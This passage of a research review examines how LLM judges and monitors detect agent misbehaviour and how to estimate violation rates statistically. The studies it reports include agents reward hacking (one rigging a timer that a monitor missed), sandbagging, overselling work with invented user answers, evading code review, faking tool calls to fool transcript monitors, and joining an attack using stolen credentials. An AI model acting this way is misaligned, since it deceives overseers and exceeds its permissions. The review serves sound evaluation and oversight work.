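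For most behavioural constraints, it makes sense to correct oversights and look for missing evidence first, then report any remaining disputes and send them to the rule's author. The author's answer should apply only to later runs. Applying it to earlier ones holds the agent to a rule it was never given, which can change the result. When Tang and colleagues judged Gemini's stored outputs by a looser rule, 34.0% were unsafe, but when they gave Gemini that rule and ran it again, only 15.0% were. The rate was also lower after a new run for each of the other four models.

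If the shop decides that "Thursday is fine" is not a confirmation, it can add that to the agent's instructions and count the next such swap as a violation. The original kettle run would still be contested under the rule the agent had at the time.

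## Evidence from deployed agents and large transcript reviews

Most of the studies so far constructed cases to test a judge. Studies of deployed agents show which defects arise without an experimenter designing them, what rubrics people write under ordinary conditions, and what happens after a judge reports a problem. Companies that run these agents use the verdicts to make decisions, such as whether to release a new version. However, these studies rarely include a control, and the runs that people read closely are often ones that already looked suspicious.

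How thorough a review must be depends on its purpose. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of searching for coding agents that delete databases. Such events are rare, so people can check every flagged case by hand, and the priority is to avoid misses. A team that wants to publish a violation rate has to know about both missed violations and false flags.

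### A release gate disconnected from its judge

In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in Southeast Asia. All three work at Lumivate, which developed the agent. The agent fills a cart over several messages and may place the order only after the customer confirms, much like the shop's agent in the kettle case. The agent was a live product, but a program simulated the customers. It generated conversations with a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin, each with five to nine customer messages.

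An LLM judge marked each conversation pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate release gate determined whether the conversation passed. People then read the conversations and the agent's tool calls in full.

| Batch | What people confirmed | Caught automatically | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 conversations | 9 recurring patterns | 2 (22%) | 6–55% |
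| 100 conversations | 23 defects | 0 (0%) | 0–14% |

The "one in five" in the title is a pooled estimate of about 18%. The team treats it as a rough guide because the batches count different things. The two rows may not measure the same mechanism either. The gate passed all 100 conversations, which, judging by their numbering, include the earlier 31. So the two patterns caught in the first batch probably came from a log that fills automatically when the judge gives a low score, not from the gate.

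The gate passed every conversation in a later set of 220, although the judge had written a bug note on 125 of them. Of those notes, 114 described a problem with the order confirmation or the cart, and the judge had scored 113 of the 114 under "brand voice". None of the notes could have stopped a release, because the gate does not use the judge's scores and fails a conversation only if the agent crashes, returns nothing or breaks a hard-coded check. In an older set of 381 conversations, the gate did fail 121, all because the agent had not responded.

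So a defect can get through at three points. The judge may not notice it, which is a failure of perception. The judge may notice it but have no suitable category for it, which is a failure of recording. Or the system may record it and do nothing, which is a failure of action. If the judge notices a share p of the defects, records a share r of those usefully, and the gate acts on a share a of what is recorded, then

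recall of the whole system = p × r × a

In this product, a was zero for every defect that only the judge could detect, so a more capable judge would have raised p but left the product at zero.

Each failure needs a different fix. In one conversation, the customer asked for the total for a flat white, asked two questions about coffee, and then wrote "ok cool, just confirm my order". To decide whether the agent confirmed the right order, the judge has to connect that message to an offer three messages earlier. Zhang and colleagues put their judge's chance of catching such faults near zero, though they give no counts, and suggest showing it the cart before and after each message. To fix the recording failure, they propose new rubric categories, because 15 of the 30 recurring patterns they found concerned state-tracking, guardrails, recovery or safety, which the rubric did not cover. Fixing the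 failure to act means connecting the scores to the gate.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detects a defect but the system discards its note. The claim that notes are discarded is well supported, because it follows from how the software works. The claim that the judge detects real defects is less certain, because nobody checked whether the notes were right. In a separate exercise, two people labelled 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and together they found 16, or 20%. If the same share of the 220 conversations had a defect, at most 44 of the judge's 125 notes could be correct, and at least 81 would be false alarms.

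The two readers may have missed some defects, since in seven of their eight disagreements one of them had overlooked a real fault. The 80 conversations may also differ from the 220. Still, a gate that blocked a release on every note could have been wrong more often than right. The team acknowledges that it has not measured the judge's specificity, and it has not yet tested the new categories.

The data also come from only one product, one brand and one judge, and a single analyst did the review that identified the 23 defects. The developers know how the system is connected better than an outsider would, but they also decided what counted as a defect. The program that generated the conversations favoured complicated ones, such as those with large groups or dietary restrictions, where the gate does worst. The percentages will differ elsewhere, but any company can check in an afternoon whether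 its judge's scores reach the decision they are supposed to inform.

### Searching ten thousand runs for misbehaviour

METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses LLM judges to look for runs that would distort its results. To find out how well these judges work, METR released a dataset called MALT in 2025. It holds 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts.

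| Kind of run | Runs | Reviewed by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour that nobody prompted | 171 | Yes |
| Misbehaviour that METR prompted | 1,505 | Yes |
| Benign | 1,014 | Yes |
| Presumed benign | 8,229 | No |

METR found the unprompted cases by looking for anomalous scores, searching for words such as "cheating", "exploit" and "hack", and having models classify some transcripts. People then read every candidate case of reward hacking before it went into the dataset. Checking scores can reveal tricks that the agent never mentions, and searching for keywords can find attempts that did not change the score. Neither method helps much with failed attempts that the agent didn't mention, so METR warns against using how often the labels appear to measure how often the behaviour occurs.

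METR estimates that 6% of the unreviewed runs have the wrong label. That would be about 490 runs with some undetected misbehaviour, nearly three times the number of unprompted cases it confirmed, so it tested its monitors only on the reviewed runs. METR judged that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of benign runs. At that false-alarm rate, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability).

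These figures probably overstate the monitors' performance. METR's search methods had already found the reward hacks used in the test, and hacks that leave no unusual score or suspicious wording may be harder for a monitor to catch too. Most of the sandbagging cases were staged. METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then had another model edit its reasoning to remove any mention of the instruction. METR found no severe unprompted sandbagging to compare them with.

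Hiding the agent's reasoning made monitors worse at detecting sandbagging but made little difference for reward hacking. METR's explanation is that a hack usually leaves code behind, while a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. However, few of the reward-hacking runs had visible reasoning, so the evidence for the reward-hacking result is weak.

Some of the missed hacks were obvious. In one run, the agent was supposed to make a program faster but instead altered the clock so that the scorer would measure a thousandth of the real time. A comment in the agent's code described the trick. The monitor, OpenAI's o4-mini, gave the run a suspicion score of 0 out of 10, with the explanation that the agent had not tampered with any timers. METR also reports that its monitors missed a few obvious hacks during real evaluations, which it discovered only because it was also using other methods.

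### Sessions with real users

The evidence closest to everyday use comes from *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, an August 2026 study from the research organisation Transluce. It covers 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents for their own work, drawn from the public dataset SWE-chat and from Transluce's own staff. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 5, checked the sessions for overselling, where the agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, where the agent weakens a review process without permission. In SWE-chat, 1.8% of sessions contained severe overselling and 1.9% contained severe monitor evasion.

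In one case of overselling, an agent was supposed to interview the user about a planned feature, but a broken tool returned an empty reply to all sixteen of its questions. After each one, the agent recorded a specific choice that the user had supposedly made. It then saved the choices in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user wrote back to ask where the answers had come from. This complaint from a real user confirms the judge's verdict in a way that a simulated conversation cannot.

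A model drafted each rubric from a short description and some annotated examples, and people rewrote it where necessary. The team then ran the draft on 100 randomly chosen sessions, read cases that the judge had flagged as severe, and compared its verdicts with a small set of human labels. For each severe flag, a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued that the agent had done nothing wrong and then decided whether to overturn the flag. People reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed and revised the rubric again.

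Most of this work guards against false alarms. Only the small set of human labels could have revealed many misses, and the study gives no recall figure. The rubric also requires the judge to treat a case as not severe when evidence is missing. The rates are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, particularly for omissions. The judge could sometimes spot an agent that declared work ready without starting a required review, but the team found these cases difficult because confirming that the review never started means checking the entire transcript.

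The 1.9% figure also depends heavily on one user, whose sessions supplied almost half of the severe cases of monitor evasion. The team suspects this is because the user had written explicit rules for code review. Many other sessions had no review process to evade. A detailed specification gives the agent more rules to break and the judge more violations to find, so the rate partly measures how many users write such rules. It would be easier to interpret if it covered only sessions with a review rule.

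Transcripts from real users also contain contested cases. One agent repeatedly merged code and overrode the protection on the main branch, and the user just gave it more changes to commit. The user may have been glad to skip the usual procedure, or may not have noticed. As with "Thursday is fine", the transcript doesn't show what the user meant to permit.

### Audits of benchmark passes

Evaluators also review transcripts to find out whether an agent earned its score. Hamin and Edelman describe how the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, searched the logs of its past evaluations for cheating, which they define as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the benchmark implements it. The share of logs in which an agent succeeded by cheating ranged from 0.1% for one kind of cheating on a coding benchmark to 4.8%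 on a cybersecurity benchmark, where agents crashed the target server with a generic attack instead of using the specified vulnerability.

CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that three models reviewed each transcript using a rubric that listed the known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to count and what to leave out. An "other" category let reviewers record unfamiliar tricks, which the judge in the ordering system could not do. Each reviewer gave its confidence from 1 to 10 and cited the relevant messages. A run counted as cheating if the average confidence was at least 5.

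According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the team began by making its reviewers flag too much on purpose, for instance by asking them to flag every internet search. People then read the flags, refined the rubric to remove false alarms, and saved their labels for later tests. The reviewers became more reliable when they were given a description of the intended solution, because a shortcut is hard to recognise without knowing the proper route. It also helped to tell them whether the agent had succeeded, which they struggled to work out from the transcript.

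Some false alarms came from faults in the rules. The instructions for the cybersecurity benchmark had forbidden agents to look up additional details of the vulnerability, but CAISI thought it reasonable for them to download the target's source code, as a human researcher would. The new instructions allow the download and forbid looking up exploit code. With the clearer rules, the reviewers raised fewer false alarms. The people who ran this test could fix the rule themselves because they had the authority to say what it meant.

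CAISI presents its rates as lower bounds because its reviewers will have missed some cheating. The rates are lower bounds only if nearly all the flagged runs involved cheating, and the account of its practices gives no accuracy figure for the final system. On a benchmark with a reported rate of 0.1%, wrongly flagging one honest run in a thousand would produce the same rate even if no run involved cheating.

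A larger audit relied on few human labels to validate its verdicts. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) used an LLM judge to review 3,810 runs that had passed their tests on five benchmarks. The judge sorted them into legitimate passes, passes obtained by reward hacking, and unearned passes without enough evidence of hacking. The third category is a sensible precaution, because it lets the audit reject a score without accusing the agent of hacking. To validate the procedure, two authors independently labelled 39 runs, about 1% of the total. Even if a judge matched all 39 labels, its true error rate could be as high as 7%, or about 280 of the 3,810 verdicts.

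Audits also differ in what they count, so their rates are not comparable. The audit above looked only at runs that passed, so it missed every failed attempt to cheat. MALT counts attempts whether or not they worked. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long programming tasks, used an LLM judge to give each of 1,300 runs a suspicion score from 0 to 1. A first step towards an exploit, such as opening a solution file, scores about 0.3, and a deliberate bypass in the submitted work scores at least 0.85. Such a score distinguishes attempts from successes if the audit reports both thresholds.

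How evaluators treat flagged runs can matter more than the flags themselves. METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half of the time. It reported that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* gives a range of 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR handled the cheating attempts. A more accurate judge would not settle whether a run that cheated should count as a failure, a success or no evidence either way.

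### Models as analysts of other agents' conduct

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports on about 1,300 of the agents' transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. Three people had six days on site, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

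The investigators noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the reviewed agent's point of view without questioning it. In one example, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository, with a harmless-looking description. The instance that wrote this up did not make clear that it was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second instance to review the episode, it suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

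This observation rests on the impressions of experienced readers. METR gives no count of how often it happened and did not compare GPT-5.6 Sol with other analysts on the same transcripts. The cause is unknown. About 5% of the agents involved were themselves instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, so a preference for its own kind might contribute, but reading a very long account from one point of view could have the same effect on any model. The investigators think different prompts would partly help. They saw no sign that the model was lying to them, though they doubt they would have noticed.

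The analysts also made simpler mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data for a chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. People caught these errors only after some time, because both the messages and the models' reports about them were hard to understand out of context. Human spot-checks of an LLM judge give little protection if each one takes hours of background reading.

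Some questions were easier to verify, such as whether the transcripts covered the incident. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the board, tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it, and estimated that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity. The anecdotes that the models picked out could not have supported this estimate, because they were not a random sample and cannot show what was typical.

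The incident also casts doubt on the assumption, made whenever a trajectory is judged, that the transcript is accurate. The agents wrongly believed that a model would read their transcripts to check how they had obtained their answers, so they worked on ways to falsify the transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one faked tool call, where the agent appeared to run one command but ran another. The fakes METR found were all small experiments and easy to spot. It looked for subtler ones and found none, but a good enough fake could not be detected from the transcript alone. A judge could check the transcript against a log that is kept outside the agent's working environment and that the agent cannot alter.

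## Statistical theory for estimating violation rates from an imperfect judge

CAISI's cheating rates and the rates of misconduct in real coding sessions both start from a count of cases that LLM judges flagged. That count includes false alarms and omits violations the judges missed. If evaluators know how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can estimate the violation rate from its flags, though the estimate may still be too uncertain to use.

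### From the flag rate to the violation rate

Let θ be the true violation rate, r the judge's recall and s its specificity. The judge flags a share r of the violating runs and a share 1 − s of the compliant ones, so its flag rate is

p = rθ + (1 − s)(1 − θ) = (r + s − 1)θ + (1 − s)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + s − 1) / (r + s − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical tests in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). The paper shows that the share of positive tests is a poor estimate of how common a disease is.

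| Flag rate | Recall | Specificity | Estimated violation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.80 | 0.95 | 9.3% |
| 12% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 2.9% |
| 4% | 0.80 | 0.95 | −1.3% |

In the first row, the judge flags 120 of every 1,000 runs. About 75 of those flags are real violations and 45 are false alarms, and the judge misses another 19 violations. The flag rate is therefore somewhat higher than the true violation rate.

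In the second row, about 97 of the 120 flags are false alarms. An evaluator who knows only that specificity is between 0.90 and 0.95 cannot tell whether the agent breaks the rule in 3% of runs or in 9%. Uncertainty about recall matters much less here. With specificity at 0.95, the estimate is 10.8% if recall is 0.70 and 8.2% if recall is 0.90.

The third row gives a negative violation rate, which is impossible. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 should flag about 50 of 1,000 runs even if all of them comply, and this one flagged 40. In a sample of 1,000, that could be chance. If the judge flagged 400 of 10,000 runs, chance would be a poor explanation, and the specificity on these runs would have to be higher than 0.95. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing* describes a negative estimate as inconsistent with the assumed error rates. The evaluator should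 recheck the specificity and report an upper limit for the violation rate, because rounding the estimate up to zero and calling the agent compliant would hide the inconsistency.

Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, say that the correction commonly produces negative estimates. They also object that it treats recall and specificity as known when both are estimated from data. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) uses a judge to check whether recommended items exist in a catalogue. For one set of films, it had only three labels from which to estimate specificity, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

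Statisticians call the denominator, r + s − 1, Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags violating and compliant runs equally often. When the index is 0, the flags carry no information about violations and the formula divides by zero. When it is close to 0, dividing by it turns small errors in the numerator into large errors in the estimate.

When violations are rare, most of the error in the measured rate comes from false alarms. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pinterest in which an LLM labels samples of posts every day. If 0.1% of views go to violating posts, and a judge has a recall of 0.90 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, the measured rate will be 0.19%, nearly double the true rate. The team normally publishes the uncorrected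 rate, but corrects it once the false-alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

### Prediction-powered inference

A second method, prediction-powered inference (PPI), does not need separate estimates of recall and specificity. People label a small random sample of runs, and the judge labels both that sample and a much larger set. Let h be the violation rate that people found in the small sample, p_h the judge's flag rate on the same sample, and p its flag rate on the large set. Then

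θ = p − (p_h − h)

The term in brackets is the judge's average error where people can check it. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human result and lets the judge adjust it by a chosen amount λ:

θ = h + λ(p − p_h)

Setting λ = 1 gives plain PPI, and setting λ = 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best λ depends on how strongly those verdicts correlate with the human ones.

Suppose people find violations in 50 of 500 runs (10.0%). The judge flags 64 of those 500 (12.8%) and 12.0% of another 10,000. Plain PPI gives 12.0 − (12.8 − 10.0) = 9.2%. The best λ is about 0.57, so PPI++ gives 10.0 − 0.57 × (12.8 − 12.0), or about 9.5%. The judge flagged a slightly higher share of the small sample than of the large set, which suggests that the small sample happened to contain a higher share of violations.

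*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of each estimate. Its formulas give the following margins for 500 labelled and 10,000 unlabelled runs, assuming a true rate of 9.3%, recall of 0.80 and specificity of 0.95.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.5 points |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on the same 500 runs | ±2.9 points |
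| PPI | ±2.3 points |
| PPI++ | ±1.9 points |

In this example, Rogan-Gladen does worse than ignoring the judge's verdicts. PPI++ does best, but the 10,000 extra verdicts improve the estimate only about as much as 375 more human labels would.

Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples PPI has lower variance than Rogan-Gladen unless the judge is perfect, and that PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard method can be. They also tested the methods on people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, using 40 to 50 human labels per comparison. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while those from Rogan-Gladen were 76 to 96 points wide, which made them almost uninformative. Intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts were narrow, but for some pairs of models they never contained the true value.

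The proof assumes that people label a random sample of the runs in question. Rogan-Gladen has an advantage when no such sample is available, because its label requirements differ from the other method's.

| | Rogan-Gladen | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|
| What must carry over from the labelled runs | The judge's recall and specificity | The whole mix of runs, or known sampling probabilities to correct it |
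| Can the labelled runs contain extra violations? | Yes, if they are no easier or harder to judge | Only with reweighting |
| Effect of a weak judge | The estimate becomes unstable | The estimate falls back on the human labels |
| Labels for a new agent | Reusable if the error rates stay the same | New ones needed |

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies Rogan-Gladen to LLM judges and adds a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in recall and specificity. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that PPI++ cannot avoid the trade-off by using labels from another agent. It is then unbiased only if λ equals 1 divided by Youden's index, which makes it the same as Rogan-Gladen.

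### The cost of calibration

*A simple nomogram for sample size for estimating sensitivity and specificity* gives the usual formula for the number of labels that calibration takes. To estimate recall r to within L, with 95% confidence and a violation rate θ, an evaluator needs

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / (L² × θ)

random labels. For a recall of 0.80 to within 0.10, that means about 61 real violations, or some 1,230 labelled runs at a violation rate of 5%. Specificity is cheaper because compliant runs are plentiful. Pinning down a specificity of 0.95 to within 0.02 takes about 480 random labels at the same violation rate.

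Specificity should also be measured more precisely than recall if the aim is to estimate a rate. At a violation rate of 5%, an error in the false-alarm rate shifts the Rogan-Gladen estimate 19 times as much as an equal error in recall. Mohammadi's step-checking judge raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but that is too few runs to measure specificity precisely, because the result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. If 5% of traffic were faulty, anywhere from 55% to 100% of the judge's flags could be correct.

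Stratified sampling reduces the number of labels needed. The evaluator divides the runs into groups, labels more runs where violations are likely, and weights the results by each group's share of all runs. Suppose a simple search picks out 2,000 of 10,000 runs in which the agent changed an order without an obvious yes from the customer, and these contain 450 of the 500 violations. Labelling about 370 of them and 245 of the other 8,000 would estimate recall about as precisely as labelling 1,230 runs at random. The saving is approximate because the sample of 245 would contain only one or two violations.

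Grouping runs by the judge's own verdict helps much less with estimating recall. Missed violations are scarce among the runs the judge cleared, so the evaluator still has to read many of those runs to find them. Grouping runs by a signal that does not come from the judge is more useful.

At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues sample posts in proportion to their views multiplied by a risk score from another model, which raised the share of violations in their samples by a factor of 6 to 11. A poor risk score widens the interval but doesn't bias the estimate, because the weighting accounts for the known sampling probabilities. In their simulations, moderate use of the score narrowed the interval by about 46%, but relying on it too heavily made the interval nearly three times as wide because a few heavily weighted posts dominated the result.

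Leaving out the sampling weights can substantially bias the estimated violation rate. ScopeBench's expert audit sampled 50 flagged and 50 cleared runs, although the judge had flagged only 331 of the 1,213 runs it reviewed. The table shows the Rogan-Gladen estimates for three versions of the judge's specificity, with recall at 100%.

| Source of the specificity | Specificity | Estimated violation rate in the 1,213 runs |
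|---|---|---|
| 100 trajectories from the companion study | 65.4% | −11% |
| The audit, unweighted | 78.1% | 7% |
| The audit, weighted to the judge's actual verdicts | 90.5% | 20% |

Caldwell and colleagues correctly use the last row. The first row fails because human reviewers had disagreed on more than half of the compliant trajectories in that set, so they were unusually hard to recognise as compliant, and the specificity measured there did not carry over.

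A judge's verdicts can also replace human labels if an evaluator is willing to run more tests. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) tests a system until an upper bound on its risk falls below a threshold. With GPT-5.6 Luna as a labeller that was right 81.6% of the time, a procedure based on PPI needed about 70% fewer true labels than one that used a true label for every session, but it needed 8,943 test sessions instead of 3,045. For an agent that works for hours on each task, the extra sessions could cost more than the labels.

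*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a software library for these designs that combines PPI++ with stratified sampling, and tests it on 568 agent conversations with 100 labels. About 52.5% of those conversations were risky, so the test does not show how well the library works when violations are rare.

### Boundedly bad judges

With only a few dozen labels, an estimate of recall or specificity can land on an implausible value and take the violation rate with it. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, limit the damage by restricting how bad or good the judge may be. Their method has three steps:

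1. Count how often the judge and the human labels agree and disagree on the small labelled set.
2. Use those counts to compute a range for recall and another for the false-alarm rate, each with a 75% probability of containing the true value.
3. Find the violation rate, recall and false-alarm rate that best explain all the data, including the judge-only verdicts, while keeping the two error rates inside their ranges.

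For example, if people found eight violations and the judge flagged seven of them, step 2 would give a range of about 0.65 to 0.93 for recall. The ranges narrow with more labels.

The restriction reduces the estimate's variance but biases it if the range excludes the true value. More data won't remove this bias if the range stays fixed, so the method suits small samples, where random error is the larger problem.

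On data about toxic comments and unsafe chatbot answers, Shen and colleagues cut the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best existing methods. A version that groups cases by the judge's confidence cut it by up to about 30%. The typical error therefore fell by up to roughly 5% and 16%, which is useful but does not remove the need for labels. Their theory covers only fixed values for the judge's error rates, whereas the method they tested estimates ranges for those rates from the same labels it uses to fit the violation rate.

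### How errors grow with length

All of these formulas apply to whole trajectories, but a judge that labels steps separately accumulates false alarms over a run. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of compliant steps, independently, the share of clean 200-step trajectories with at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Specificity for the whole run is then only 37%, although the judge is right about 99.5% of compliant steps. Recall also rises, but only because of false alarms. A judge that catches the one violating step in a run 80% of the time flags 93% of violating runs, because it often flags a compliant step in runs where it misses the violation. To keep false alarms to 5% of clean 200-step runs, the judge could wrongly flag only about one compliant step in 3,900.

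Real errors are not independent. A judge that misreads a rule may flag every similar step in a few runs and none in the others, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer trajectories. The figure calculated by assuming independence is therefore probably too high for many judges. But *AgentProcessBench* (2026) found that judges did worse on the longest quarter of trajectories, especially at locating the first error, and that they sometimes condemned correct steps by inventing constraints. A per-step error rate measured on short runs may be too low for long ones.

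Calibrating on whole runs is safer. *E-valuator* (2025) does this for judges that score each step as an agent works. It records the highest suspicion score that each successful trajectory reached, then sets the alarm threshold so that only a chosen share of these trajectories would have crossed it. The false-alarm rate then holds for the whole trajectory with a high probability that the user also chooses, regardless of how errors within a run depend on each other. The guarantee requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs, so a threshold set on 50-step tasks may not hold for 200-step ones.

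Run length also distorts comparisons between agents. With the same 0.5% false-positive rate per step, the judge would wrongly flag 22% of clean 50-step runs. An agent that takes 200 steps to do the same work would appear to break rules much more often than one that takes 50, even if neither ever broke one.

### Comparing agents and reusing a judge

A judge can be accurate overall and still reverse a comparison. Its flag rate for an agent differs from the true violation rate by

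b = (1 − s)(1 − θ) − (1 − r)θ

which is the false alarms minus the misses, as shares of all runs. The measured difference between agents A and B is therefore wrong by b_A − b_B. Suppose recall is 0.80 for both. Agent A breaks the rule in 6% of runs, but its terse logs lower the judge's specificity to 0.90. Agent B breaks the rule in 8% of runs and the judge's specificity is 0.97. The judge flags 14.2% of A's runs and 9.2% of B's, so the more obedient agent looks worse. Correcting both with one average specificity would not repair this.

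Fiedler found such a reversal in real data. Two LLM judges graded Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead in percentage points, estimated from Mistral Large's verdicts, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
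| Rogan-Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the judge had a Youden's index of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Applying one set of error rates to both models more than doubled the raw error. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, but its interval excluded the true value.

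Fiedler recommends reporting Youden's index for each model and checking whether the values differ. In biology, that check would have given a clear warning. In mathematics, the difference was small enough to be due to chance, yet shared calibration still produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Passing the check is therefore only weak justification for sharing calibration, particularly when two agents are nearly tied.

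The same problem arises when a team calibrates a judge on one agent and then uses it on the next. The Rogan-Gladen correction still works if the judge's error rates stay the same, but to check that, people have to label runs from the new agent, so the team avoids much less labelling. Replacing the judge is easier, because the new judge can label the runs that people have already reviewed.

ScopeBench applied one pair of error rates to eight agents. For Trinity Large Thinking, the judge had flagged 9.3% of the runs without a proven violation. At a specificity of 90.5%, the judge should wrongly flag 9.5% of clean runs, so the corrected estimate was slightly negative and the team set it to zero. This treated all 16 of the judge's flags for that agent as false alarms. Some may have been real violations, but the audit covered only 100 runs across all the agents, too few to estimate a separate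 specificity for each.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) argues that researchers should test the difference they plan to report. Crayton asked six models about places, films and scientists that do not exist, varied the follow-up prompt, and counted unsupported claims. In a balanced check of 288 responses, the automatic scorer had an F1 score of 0.916, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% between prompts. With 48 responses per prompt, even this spread could be due to chance.

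A second check was more informative because it used the same 300 model-question pairs under each prompt. Compared with a neutral prompt, one that expressed certainty raised the rate of unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points when measured with the scorer, but by 2.3 points when measured with the reference labels, with an interval that included zero. Two other comparisons had the same direction under both measures. For one of those two, Crayton also applied a separate Rogan-Gladen correction to each prompt, but the resulting interval, from −14.6 to +19.7 points, was too wide to use.

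The reference labels came from another LLM, so the study shows that two automatic scorers can disagree about a difference, but not which was right. The same design can still be used to compare agents. An evaluator would give both agents the same tasks and have people label both runs of each task, which directly measures the error in the comparison.

### Silent judges and wrong labels

No correction can extract information from a judge that never flags anything. In the ordering-agent study by Zhang and colleagues, the release gate passed every conversation, so the flag rate was zero. The Rogan-Gladen numerator is then s − 1, which is zero or negative whatever the true defect rate. PPI still works but gains nothing from the judge, because p and p_h are both zero and its estimate is h, the rate that people found.

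Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a gate has a 10% flag rate and a recall of about 0.2, the true rate would be between 29% and 56%, depending on specificity. They call this a rough illustration because they had not measured specificity and their recall figure counted recurring patterns instead of individual failures.

Errors in the human labels are harder to notice. Both methods treat those labels as the truth, so if reviewers miss a fifth of violations and never raise a false alarm, the PPI estimate converges to 8% when the true rate is 10%. Collecting more such labels narrows the interval around 8% but doesn't correct the error.

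This effect can be large. In the ordering-agent study, one reader found 15 defective conversations out of 80 and the other found 9, with 8 in common. A team using only the first reader's labels would have calibrated its judge to a defect rate of 19%, and a team using only the second's to 11%. If the readers missed defects independently, the overlap suggests about 17 defective conversations in all, of which the first reader found nearly 90% and the second just over half. If both tended to overlook the same defects, the true number is higher.

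Human labels can also be biased towards the judge's verdicts. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed reviewers the judge's verdict. A reviewer who defers to it makes the judge look more accurate than it is, and the correction then removes too little of the judge's error. Blind labelling prevents this, but it does not help with contested cases, where the estimate can only be a violation rate under one reading of the rule.
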